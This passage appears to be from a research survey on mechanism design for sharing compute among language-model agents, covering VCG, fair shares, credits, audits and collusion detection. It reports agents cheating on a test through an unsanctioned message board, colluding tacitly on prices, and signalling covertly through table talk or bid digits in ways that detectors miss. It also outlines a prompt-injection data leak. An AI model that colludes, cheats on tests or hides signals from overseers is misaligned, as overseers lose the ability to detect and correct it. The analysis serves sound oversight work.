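VCG assumes that a component's payoff is its value minus what it pays. Without money, there may be no truthful rule. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, recall the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that when people may rank three or more options in any way, no reasonable voting rule except dictatorship is always truthful. Payments avoid this result only if participants value them consistently.

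Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that VCG fails for language-model agents because their preferences depend on the prompt. The thesis describes an agent that favours a lenient reading of regulations under one prompt and a strict reading under another. In the proof, an agent that currently prefers outcome A reports the values it would have had under a prompt that favoured outcome B, and Guo concludes that this false report can benefit the agent.

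The result comes from the proof's payment formula, which has the opposite sign to VCG's. In the compute example, component 1 would receive 15 for reporting truthfully instead of paying 15. If it reported 16 and left the others with a total value of 14, it would receive 35. Its payoff would rise from 57 to 85, so the formula would reward it for harming the others. Even a component whose preference never changed with the prompt would lie under that formula.

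With the correct sign, the agent's gain from the false report is the total value of B minus the total value of A, measured by its actual preferences and the others' reports. This can't be positive, because the coordinator would have chosen B after a truthful report if B had the higher total. So the proof doesn't refute VCG for an agent whose values are settled when it reports.

The assumption that components have settled values may still not hold. Suppose component 1 truthfully reports an a of 10 and receives six units of compute, and then a new prompt lowers its a to 7. The current division is now worth 58, while dividing the compute into 4, 5 and 3 units would be worth 61. Component 1's truthful report is out of date. The coordinator can ask for new reports when instructions change, as long as it can also reassign the compute.

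A more awkward problem arises when the person who writes the prompt doesn't pay the bill. Suppose a user tells component 1 that a routine job is vital, so it sincerely reports a = 13 when the true value is 10. It receives eight units, worth 48 to the user, and the VCG payment is 24. Exaggerating lowers the user's payoff from 27 to 24 if they pay, but raises it from 42 to 48 if someone else does. The incentive to be truthful therefore has to apply to whoever controls the prompt, even if the component itself reports honestly.

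Guo estimates that prompt changes cause far fewer failures than poor reasoning. Across 500 strategic games in the thesis, the estimated failure rate for four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, was 1.5% to 3.1% from prompt changes and another 11.2% to 19.3% from reasoning mistakes.

Guo recommends *obviously strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which the worst result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. Accepting or rejecting a fixed price is a simple example. An agent that reasons poorly is more likely to get a simple choice right, so the case for these mechanisms doesn't depend on the faulty proof. The retailer's price list, which is a form of VCG, has some of the same appeal.

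### Language models in a VCG auction

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether models bid truthfully in a second-price auction for one item. The three bidders had private values of 40, 65 and 90, so the best outcome was for the third to win and pay 65. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, and the third bidder won every time.

With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid exactly 90 in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a truthful auction rule doesn't guarantee that agents will bid truthfully, and that the choice of model matters as much as the mechanism.

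The 3.3% figure makes the smaller model look more dishonest than it was. Its average bid was within 1 of the true value, and if the other bidders were truthful, any bid above 65 would have won the item at the same price. Its inaccurate bids therefore gained it nothing, and they look more like errors than misreports. Such errors could be costly if rivals bid closer to the item's true value. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival's bid of 80, and a bid of 100 would beat a rival's bid of 95 but mean paying 5 more than the item was worth.

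The test used only two fairly old models and one set of values, so it provides little evidence of how current agents would behave in a larger auction. It also gave the bidders their values as part of the task. A component told only to finish its job may ignore a VCG charge unless its instructions or training make it take payments into account. An operator can instead have a small program choose the report that gives the best payoff after payment, as Zhou and colleagues did in their simulations. The program still needs an estimate of what the job is worth or how likely it is to succeed, and if that estimate comes from the language model, it may change with each query.

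## Fixed shares, credits and audits

A payment changes a component's behaviour only if the component values what it gives up. An agent told to repair a program may have no use for money, and any charge may come out of an account it never sees. The coordinator can instead fix each component's share, issue credits that can be spent only on the shared resource, or check reports and penalise the false ones.

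### Equal shares of several resources

Fixed shares are simple when there is a single resource. Every component may take an equal share, and if one wants less, the others divide what it leaves. Computer scientists call this rule max-min fairness. In the compute example, each component gets four units, and component 1 gains nothing by reporting 16 instead of 10. If component 3 wants only two units in some round, the others get five each.

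Real jobs usually need several resources in different proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues designed *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF) for this case. A component's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. DRF gives every component the same fraction of its dominant resource, and makes that fraction as large as the supplies allow.

Their example has 9 processors, 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory and two components:

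| | Needs per task | Fraction of supply per task | Tasks under DRF | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 1 processor, 4 GB | 1/9 and 2/9 | 3 | 3 processors, 12 GB |
| Component B | 3 processors, 1 GB | 1/3 and 1/18 | 2 | 6 processors, 2 GB |

Memory is A's dominant resource and processors are B's. If each receives a share x of its dominant resource, A also uses x/2 of the processors, so together they use 1.5x of them. The processors run out at x = 2/3. Both components do better than they would with half of everything, which would let A run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5. (The model allows fractions of a task.)

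Suppose B claims that each task needs 2 GB. It still gets six processors, plus 2 GB of memory that it can't use. If it claims 9 GB, memory becomes its dominant resource, the common share falls to a half, and B can run only one task.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a short general proof that such lies never help. If a false report lowers the common share or leaves it unchanged, the component gets no more of its dominant resource than it would with an honest report. If the report raises the common share, the other components receive more of everything, including a resource that had already run out, so less of that resource is left for the component that lied. They also prove that the members of a group can't all gain by lying together.

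A market doesn't offer this protection. If A and B each started with half of everything and traded at competitive prices, they would use both resources fully, and B would get 55% of the processors. Ghodsi and colleagues show that B could raise this to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB per task.

### What equal shares give up

DRF leaves 4 GB of memory idle in the example. It also doesn't account for what a task is worth, so equal shares of the 12 units of compute produce a total value of 72 instead of 76.

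The loss can be much larger. Suppose one component needs only processors, another needs only memory, and 98 others need both in equal proportion. Parkes and colleagues measure each component's benefit by the fraction of its dominant resource it can use. Giving all the processors to the first component and all the memory to the second yields a total benefit of 2. DRF gives each of the hundred components 1/99 of its dominant resource, for a total of about 1.01.

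With m resources, the total can fall to roughly 1/m of the best possible. Parkes and colleagues prove that every truthful rule of this kind, without payments, has the same weakness when there are many components, so a coordinator that doesn't use payments can't avoid it by switching to a different one.

Some tasks can't run in part. For example, an agent may need a whole model in memory before it can start. For such tasks, no truthful rule can both avoid waste and leave every component at least as well off as an equal split would. Parkes and colleagues designed a rule that does both but isn't truthful.

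Schedulers for language-model agents have begun to use DRF. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) applies it to tokens, memory and "lanes", the slots in which agents run. The paper describes a fault that shows the need for fair sharing, in which a runaway loop in a single agent used up the call limit for every agent in the system. However, its scheduling tests use simulated workloads and compare the whole scheduler with simpler queues, so they don't show how much DRF contributes.

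Equal shares also require deciding what counts as one component. Otherwise, an agent that started nine sub-agents could collect ten shares. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair share for each job as a whole and divides it among the job's agents, so a job can't gain a larger share by starting more agents.

### Credits that run out

Fixed shares give a component the same amount of the resource whether its need in a round is urgent or not. Credits let it give up the resource in one round and claim it in another. The coordinator issues each component a limited stock of credits once, before a series of many rounds, and the credits have no value outside the system. It then sells the resource for credits in every round.

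Suppose two components compete for one fast server in each of 100 rounds. In any round, each component has a one in four chance of an urgent job, for which the server is worth 10. Otherwise its job is routine and the server is worth 2. If there is no charge for the server and it goes to whoever claims to have an urgent job, both components always make that claim and a coin flip decides. Each then gets about 200 in value over the 100 rounds.

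Now suppose each component has 125 credits, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both bid their true values, each spends an average of 1.25 credits per round, so their credits last until about the end. The server goes to an urgent job whenever there is one, and each component gets a value of about 275. A component that instead bids 10 every time wins more often at first, but it spends 2.75 credits per round, runs out after about 45 rounds, and ends up with a value of about 159.

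The component only needs to account for the fact that a credit spent on a routine job now may be unavailable for an urgent one later. It doesn't need to value credits for their own sake. The template in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) enforces the limit by treating all of a component's later bids as zero once its remaining credits can't cover the largest possible charge.

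Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021), in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, showed how to convert any one-round mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits. They proved that both the gain from false reports and the loss of efficiency shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), the planner in their method estimates how much each user would have spent in the version with money and issues about that much in credits at the start.

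This requires information about how each component's needs vary. An earlier version of the work by Gorokh and colleagues showed that samples can be enough, with roughly twice the computation. But in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) warn that such samples usually come from past reports, which the participants may have distorted. A component that expects its record to determine its next stock has a reason to overstate its needs.

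A weaker guarantee needs much less information. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) shows that a participant spending credits in first-price auctions can secure nearly half of its ideal result whatever the others do, without knowing their preferences or strategies. The ideal is the best result it could get while leaving the others their shares.

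Organisations already use artificial currencies to allocate university courses, donations to food banks and capacity on cloud computing platforms, according to *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023). In these cases, the participants expect to take part again, and someone maintains their accounts.

### When saving makes no sense

A component that optimises only for the current round gains nothing by saving credits. It will bid 10 for routine jobs, taking the server from urgent ones until its credits run out. Many language-model agents work this way because the operator starts them for one job and shuts them down afterwards. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often overspent even within a single task, so they may be unable to save across a hundred tasks. A longer-lived program or the agent's owner could instead hold the account and decide how much the agent may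 bid for each job.

Replacement creates a similar problem for components that do plan ahead. Suppose component 1 plans its bids on the basis that a new version will take over after round 60. If it bids truthfully, it will have about 50 credits left that it can no longer use, so it has a reason to spend them on routine jobs before the takeover. A successor that inherits the empty account then has no credits to bid with, but giving it a fresh 125 would make replacement a way to get more credits.

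Credits don't restrain a component that can get more whenever it runs out. In the example, a component with unlimited refills that always bids 10 gets a value of about 350, compared with 275 for truthful bidding. Its truthful rival gets only 125. New accounts, gifts from other components and automatic resets could all have this effect. Some systems deliberately let participants earn credits, for example by giving way to others. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) notes that this makes the movement of budgets much harder to analyse. Letting components earn credits need not ruin the scheme if a component gives up about as much value to earn a credit as it gains by spending one.

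### How often to check

An audit can discourage lying even if the component pays nothing for the resource. Suppose a lie gains g, and the coordinator catches it with probability p. A component that gets caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. On average, the lie then earns

(1 − p)g − pF,

compared with zero for honesty. Honesty is at least as good if

p(g + F) ≥ g.

When compute was free, component 1 gained 8 by reporting 16 instead of 10. If the coordinator catches one in ten such lies, the penalty F must be at least 72 to deter them. If the penalty can't exceed 12, the coordinator must catch at least 40% of them.

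These figures assume the coordinator can take the gain back, which it usually can't if component 1 has already used the compute. The condition then becomes pF ≥ g, so a detection rate of 10% requires a penalty of at least 80, and a maximum penalty of 12 requires a detection rate of at least two thirds.

Excluding a component from later rounds can impose a large penalty without money. An honest component 1 gets a value of 42 per round from free compute, so it loses 84 if it is excluded for two rounds. But exclusion also lowers the system's total value by 27 in each of those rounds, because the other two components can produce at most 49 with all 12 units. Exclusion is also a weak penalty for a component that the operator was going to shut down anyway.

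Audits can also mistake an honest error for a lie. Suppose an honest component is wrongly fined F in 2% of rounds but loses nothing else. If audits have a 10% chance of catching a real lie and the coordinator takes back the gain from any lie it catches, F must now be at least 90 rather than 72. At F = 90, an honest component loses an average of 1.80 per round. The 2% rate may be optimistic if the coordinator treats every wrong forecast as a lie, because models make large errors when forecasting their own token use.

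### Checking before or after the award

The coordinator has more power if it can check a report before handing anything over. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied a planner that has one item to give away, can't use money, and knows roughly how much each participant is likely to value the item. The planner can first check a participant's true value, at a cost. Checking everyone would be wasteful, so the researchers looked for the rule with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of checks.

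The best rule uses a favoured participant and a threshold. Suppose a check costs 1, the threshold is 5 and component 1 is the favourite. If components 2 and 3 report values of 4 and 5, subtracting the cost of a check leaves 3 and 4. Both are below the threshold, so component 1 gets the item without a check. If component 2 instead reports 8, subtracting the cost leaves 7, which is above the threshold. The planner then checks whichever of the three components has the highest report after subtracting checking costs, and gives it the item only if its report is true.

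Components can't gain by exaggerating under this rule. Components 2 and 3 can win only by passing a check. Component 1 can win without a check only when the others report low values, and its own report then makes no difference. The planner saves money on checks but sometimes gives the item to component 1 when another component could have used it better.

Dai and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the planner starts with no information about how the participants' values vary, can audit only the winner, and only after the award, and can't take the item back. The planner can still punish a liar by treating it less favourably in later rounds. Auditing winners at a fixed rate works, but the planner must then accept either many audits or a large loss of value.

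Their adaptive rule does much better. It keeps the total expected loss of value below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and the number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the bound on audits. That bound also rises with the cube of the number of participants, so ten times as many participants multiply it by a thousand. The rule could help a coordinator with a few long-lived components a good deal, but probably not one with hundreds of short-lived agents.

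### What a check can establish

Actual use is usually the easiest thing to verify, at least for whoever runs the machines. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that DRF can measure what each user consumes instead of asking them. Lee and colleagues take this further with Duru, a scheduler that uses measurements of waiting and completed work to estimate how far each agent has fallen behind an equal share of the machine. It serves those furthest behind first.

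The bookkeeping took 0.3% to 0.8% of running time. In tests on three models, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of slowdown, adjusted for overall load, by 44.4% on average. It completed between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work as the best existing system. The overhead and any lost work are small compared with the improvement for the worst-served agents, and no agent has to report anything.

Counting tokens may still be a poor way to meter use, because two agents that produce the same number of tokens may use very different amounts of machine time. Lee and colleagues kept 32 requests running together and made the text each one carried 32 times as long. The time for each step of output rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.8 for two of the models, but only 1.1 for the third.

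A meter can't detect the lie in the compute example either. When component 1 reports 16, it receives ten units and uses all ten, because each one is worth something to it. It misreports how much the compute is worth, which a meter doesn't measure. To check that, the coordinator might have to rerun the job with six units and compare the results.

Urgency is difficult to verify for the same reason. A coordinator can look up a written deadline, but it can't easily find out how much harm missing it would do. If a component claims that a cheaper method would have failed, somebody has to try that method to check. A stated 60% chance of success is hard to refute from one job, which is why audited pivot scoring relies on average scores over many outcomes. Audits therefore work best on reports of things that leave a physical trace, and a coordinator should base its allocations on those reports where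 it can.

### Scoring reports against one another

*Peer prediction* is designed to reward honest reports when nobody can check the truth. It scores each component's report by how well that report fits those of others that observed the same thing. Suppose a server is overloaded half the time, and two components each get a private reading of its state that is correct 90% of the time. If the coordinator rewards them when their reports agree, and one is honest, the other does best by being honest too, in which case they agree 82% of the time.

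But they can do better by always reporting that the server is fine, because they then agree every time. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither component gains by changing its report alone and the reports contain no information.

A common remedy is to subtract the rate at which the components' reports on different jobs agree. Honest components then score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, while components that always give the same answer score 1 − 1 = 0. This removes the simplest uninformative equilibrium, but others remain. If both components ignore the server and report whether the job's identification number is even, they agree every time on the same job and half the time on different jobs, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is more than honest components score.

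Such a pattern could arise among language models without being planned. Ezaki and colleagues found that models from two developers usually made the same choice when given the same identifier. Agreement between models may therefore come from shared tendencies rather than from the facts. Occasional checks against the truth would help distinguish the two.

Peer prediction also can't verify information that only one component has. Only component 1 observes its a, so there is no second reading to compare. Dai and colleagues describe one exception, from 2022 work by Yin and others. If all participants' needs follow the same statistical pattern, a planner can detect exaggeration by comparing one participant's reports with the rest. But when components do different jobs, an unusually high report may be true.

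### Whether a penalty deters an AI component

The deterrence condition assumes that the component would rather avoid the penalty. Training can produce this tendency without the component understanding the penalty, if the penalty reduces the reward that the component learns from. Shao, Shimizu and colleagues tested this in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025), using a simulated market where 12 learning programs traded electricity between households. False bids could be profitable because the market used VCG payments with an approximate allocation.

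The programs kept misreporting at half the baseline penalty, but quickly and reliably learned to bid truthfully at double the baseline. In another test with a fixed penalty, more than 90% of bids were truthful when the allocation achieved at least 80% of the best total value. When it achieved 60% or less, the programs consistently learned to exploit the market.

The formula that Shao and colleagues give for a sufficient penalty looks too low in general. It caps the gain from lying at a fraction of what one trader adds to the market. Under VCG, however, a trader also benefits if its false bid steers the rough calculation towards a better result for the others, so the gain could be a similar fraction of the whole market's value. The experiments also assume that the operator can compare each bid with the trader's true valuation, which a real operator does not know.

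Training also discourages only the lies that the audit can detect. Shao and colleagues allow for measurement noise by ignoring errors in bids within a set distance of the true value, so a program in their market loses nothing by shading its bid within that margin. If an audit checks compute requests only against metered use, training against it could teach a component to use everything it asks for, even if it needs less.

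An operator can also replace components that fail audits, which doesn't require any component to respond to penalties. If audits have a 10% chance of catching a lie each round, a component that always lies has a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. But if audits also have a 2% false alarm rate per round, an honest component has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty rounds, so replacing components after one finding would remove most of the honest ones too. Replacement also achieves nothing if the new component is a copy of the same model with the same prompt.

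A language model might also read about the penalty in its instructions and take it into account while working. Zhou and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this because fewer agents inflated their confidence once the stated payoffs included an accuracy score. But those agents had been told to consider their payoffs. An agent told only to finish its job may ignore a penalty just as it may ignore a VCG charge.

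The coordinator can charge the fine to the agent's owner instead. The owner then has a reason to change the prompt, the model or the spending limits, although a short job may be over before the bill arrives.

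## Components that act together

VCG payments make an accurate report the best choice for a component that acts alone, but two components can gain by lying together. In the compute example, components 2 and 3 have true values of 8 and 6 for a. If they agree to report 7 and 5 while component 1 still reports 10, the division with the greatest reported value gives the three components 6⅔, 3⅔ and 1⅔ units respectively.

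Each component pays an amount equal to the loss it appears to cause the others. Without component 2, the other two would receive 8.5 and 3.5 units, with a reported value of 60.25. With it, their reported value is 51.39, so component 2 pays the difference of 8.86. Without component 3, the other two would receive 7.5 and 4.5 units, with a reported value of 68.25. With it, their reported value is 63.39, so component 3 pays 4.86.

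| Component | True value of its units | Payment | Payoff | Payoff if all are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.44 | 11.11 | 33.33 | 27 |
| 2 | 22.61 | 8.86 | 13.75 | 12 |
| 3 | 8.61 | 4.86 | 3.75 | 3 |

The pair's combined payoff rises from 15 to 17.5 when both misreport. Each component's false report lowers its own payoff by 0.33, as VCG is designed to ensure, but also reduces its partner's payment. Component 2's false report saves component 3 a total of 1.08, and component 3's saves component 2 a total of 2.08.

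Component 1 gains most, although it took no part in the misreporting. The coordinator's income falls from 34 to 24.83, while total value barely changes, from 76 to 75.67. With a larger misreport of 6 and 2, the pair's combined payoff is 20 and total value drops to 72. Component 3 then gets no compute, so component 2 has to compensate it somehow, perhaps by yielding to it in a later round.

### What counts as collusion

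Behaviour that benefits components at the expense of the system's objective is collusion only if each component's choice depends on the others going along with it. Components can collude without exchanging messages.

Synchronisation lacks this dependence. The nine agents that all requested server A weren't relying on one another, and they lost two jobs because of the crowding. If they had agreed that seven would use A and two would use B, they would have been acting jointly, but this would be useful cooperation because the system would also have gained. In tacit coordination, agents reach a joint pattern without messages, for instance by watching one another's bids. This can help or harm the system.

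Researchers define collusion in different ways. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and others that depends only on results, not on secrecy or intent. The colluders must all do better than under some alternative set of strategies, and their victims must all do worse. Rose and colleagues require communication, though they count seeing another agent's past actions as communication. They also let the operator decide which actions are harmful, because language models may not have consistent preferences by which to measure a gain.

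### Two copies that bid low

Copies of one model are a hard case for any of these definitions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a bidding game that shows why. Two agents bid for one unit of a resource. Under Johari and Tsitsiklis's rule, each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to that bid. Suppose the whole unit is worth 2 to either agent. If each maximises its own payoff in a single round, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9.

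Suppose two copies of a model both bid 0.1 in the first round, without exchanging messages. Either could increase its earnings to about 1.21 by raising its bid to about 0.35. Each copy may bid low because it expects the other to reason the same way and so make the same bid. Each copy's bid then depends on the other's, and they are colluding tacitly. But both copies may instead have underestimated the resource in the same way. If each believed the unit was worth only 0.4, then 0.1 would be its ordinary best bid, and both low bids would result from the same honest error.

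The bids and payments are identical in the two cases. An overseer could try to tell the cases apart by telling one copy that its rival is a simple program that always bids 0.1. A copy that was relying on its twin should raise its bid to about 0.35, while a mistaken copy should not change its bid.

The low bids don't change how the resource is divided, so no value is lost in that round. But the seller's income falls from 1 to 0.2, and the price falls with it, so it no longer indicates how much extra capacity would be worth. Low bids are therefore collusion only if the system's objective includes the seller's income or depends on an informative price. Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as cooperation that reaches the social optimum, because they count only what the agents have left after paying, not the seller's income.

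### How much the prompt did

Yao and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt on agents built on Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round moved to the one-round equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

A third prompt gave the agents much more guidance, including the fact that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same and their costs fall. Its stated goal was low bids, and its advice was to signal with a low bid, match a low reply and punish exploitation with a high bid. One agent soon lowered its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. Over three runs of ten rounds, the agents ended up close to the highest combined payoff.

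That text probably caused most of the shift towards low bids. The agents were following a strategy that someone had written for them, so the result is weak evidence that they would have found it themselves.

An operator could end up with such a prompt by accident. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) optimised the prompts of pricing agents for profit alone. The resulting prompts contained strategies for tacit coordination, such as keeping a steady discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties. The agents kept coordinating in markets not used in the optimisation.

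### Coordination that nobody asked for

The evidence of unprompted coordination is better for sellers, who gain from high prices much as buyers gain from low bids. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents sell competing products. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it past prices, but did not suggest coordination or let the agents exchange messages. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They rose further when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was important than when it mentioned that lower prices can increase sales.

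Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of price wars keeps prices up. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran it again from there. The agent then set a higher price, so this fear probably helps to keep prices up. A later version of the paper reports similar pricing with GPT-5.2 and similar results in first-price auctions, which are closer to components bidding for compute.

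The effect varies a lot between models. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The average price with the second prompt was below the competitive level.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in each market and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and a DeepSeek model 24%. Groups running GPT-5 nano captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. High prices alone therefore don't show that sellers have gained.

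In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), seller agents coordinated prices more when they could send each other messages, but they often earned less in the sessions where they coordinated more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seller agents that used a message channel to fix prices without being instructed to, in one case from the start.

A shared constraint may make coordination easier. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level, particularly when network limits were binding. The paper presents this as a warning, not a conclusive result.

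### Separate in name only

Components can coordinate even when they run in separate environments. Greenblatt (2026), who helped conduct METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test.

Components that have no message channel could still communicate through their bids. A component that sees its rivals' bids can read a sudden drop as an offer to cooperate, and it could hide a longer message in the last digits of its own bids. Rounding bids and publishing only totals would limit this. But copies of the same model may be able to coordinate without any signal, if each can predict the other from its own reasoning.

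*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that AIs may coordinate in unexpected ways without communicating. It lists as an open problem how to define "independence" between models for safety schemes that rely on it. Running models on separate accounts and machines is clearly not enough to make them independent.

### Detecting collusion from bids

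The false reports of 7 and 5 in the VCG example look exactly like honest reports from two components with slightly less work. Both reports could also fall because the components made the same mistake about costs. Large components bid below their true values even when they act alone, as all three did when they paid a single price. An overseer should therefore compare each component's bid with what it would bid alone, not with its true value.

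The way bids move over time gives more information. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and that this effect faded over several rounds. This is consistent with reward and punishment, but in a real system, two components acting independently could produce much the same pattern if their workloads rose and fell together.

Poor learning is another innocent explanation for high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested UCB, a standard learning rule that favours options it has tried less often. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum, although each learned only from its own profits and did not reason about its rival. Two copies that try the same prices at the same time may never learn what undercutting would earn.

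Experiments can rule out more of these explanations than records can. An overseer could change one component's bid and see whether the others retaliate, or replace component 3 with an unrelated component and see whether component 2's report rises again. Under VCG, component 2 has no reason to understate unless component 3 does the same in return. The overseer would need to repeat the swap, because a change in component 2's workload at the same moment could also affect its report.

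### Reading messages and models

Messages between components can contain an open agreement to fix bids, which is strong evidence of collusion. Ordinary messages are more ambiguous, because components also discuss who will take what when they divide up work for good reasons. Colluders can also hide their meaning. Rose and colleagues set up blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples of collusion from other tasks.

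They therefore looked at the models' internal activity. They ran committees of four agents, instructed two agents in some of the committees to collude, and trained a simple classifier to tell the colluders' activity from the honest agents'. The classifier scores each agent, and a second calculation combines the scores for the group. One version of this calculation subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

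On the blackjack games, the best detection method for each of four models gave a collusive run a higher score than an honest one at least 99% of the time. But the best method differed between models and tasks, and an overseer would have to choose one in advance. On another set of unfamiliar tasks, including sabotage of computer code, the best detector for one model caught only 38% of collusive runs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 involved collusion, this detector would catch about four and raise about ten false alarms.

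The method did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault limited their messages too much for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best of the five detectors ranked such a round above an honest one about 73% of the time, and three did no better than chance.

The agents stated reasoning about colluding in only two of the 229 cases. They may have hidden their coordination or, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, they may have judged badly. Either way, one agent approving unchecked work isn't joint behaviour. A detector trained on agents with secret instructions may be detecting secrecy, so it could miss two copies that silently reason alike. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

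### Making collusion harder

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient sellers running the same model raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one seller optimised only for the short term, and to between 2% and 8% when one was a simpler learning program. But when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the increase was still 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

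Lee's markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive overall than those with a single model. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, because it opened with high prices and the other models followed with slightly lower ones. Only the market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. An operator therefore has to test its particular mix of models.

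Limiting feedback can keep components from acting together, but it can also make them perform worse. When Yao and colleagues showed larger groups only the total of all actions, the agents no longer reached the cooperative outcome, but they also behaved erratically. Bichler and colleagues found high prices when agents saw the full history of their rivals' prices, and nearly competitive prices when agents saw summaries of their own profits. Those two designs also differed in how often and in what form the agents set prices, so feedback may not explain all of the difference. Components may also have legitimate uses for the hidden information. In the server experiment, hiding the previous round's request counts made Haiku miss far more deadlines.

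Changing which components meet makes it harder for them to return favours or punish a partner that stops cooperating. In the bidding game, an agent that keeps bidding 0.1 earns 0.9 per round. If it stops cooperating, it earns 1.21 once, then 0.5 per round if its partner retaliates in every later round. The agent therefore earns more by ending cooperation if the chance of meeting the same partner in each following round is below about 43%. With ten agents paired at random every round, that chance is 11%. However, regrouping has little effect if every new partner is a copy of the same model or can look up how an agent behaved before.

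Garra compared other remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging sellers the expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random brought them lower still. In a compute market, an artificial bidder like that would sometimes win capacity it had no use for.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research the foundation wants to fund, includes tools for designing mechanisms that promote cooperation or prevent collusion. These aims can conflict. Two components that interact every day can take turns on a fast server, where one gives way to the other's urgent job because the other is likely to do the same for it later. Regrouping components every round would remove the chance to collude, but also this reason to cooperate.

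## Oversight when no one sees the whole

Replacing a suspect component or regrouping the others requires authority over all the components, and in many systems nobody has it. The components may belong to different owners, and each owner may see only its own logs. The owners can send everything to one central reviewer or divide the work so that each overseer checks the part it can see.

### The case for dividing the work

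The case for decentralised oversight rests on three claims, all partly true: overseers close to a component know more about it, central review becomes impractical as a system grows, and a shared signal such as a price gives each overseer what it needs to know about the rest of the system.

Local knowledge is easiest to use when a component has a narrow job. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that an overseer can check such a component against a short list: which inputs it accepts, which tools it may call, which data it may read and how much of a resource it may use. For example, if an office assistant can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone, a malicious page could trick it into leaking the data, so no single assistant should be able to do all three. A local overseer can check this from the assistant's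 permissions without understanding the model.

But local overseers have interests of their own. When compute is free, component 1 raises its payoff from 42 to 50 by exaggerating its needs. An overseer who works for component 1's owner, and whose pay depends on component 1's results, earns more by not reporting the exaggeration. Someone else could pay the overseer, but the owner might still control which records the overseer sees.

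The argument about scale is that the number of checks grows much faster than the number of agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) points out that two agents that behave well separately may behave badly together, so a reviewer has to check every pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But the cost of reading the records may be a smaller problem than getting access to them or interpreting them correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) estimates that its program examined 1,228 failed runs of multi-agent systems for about $1.90 in total.

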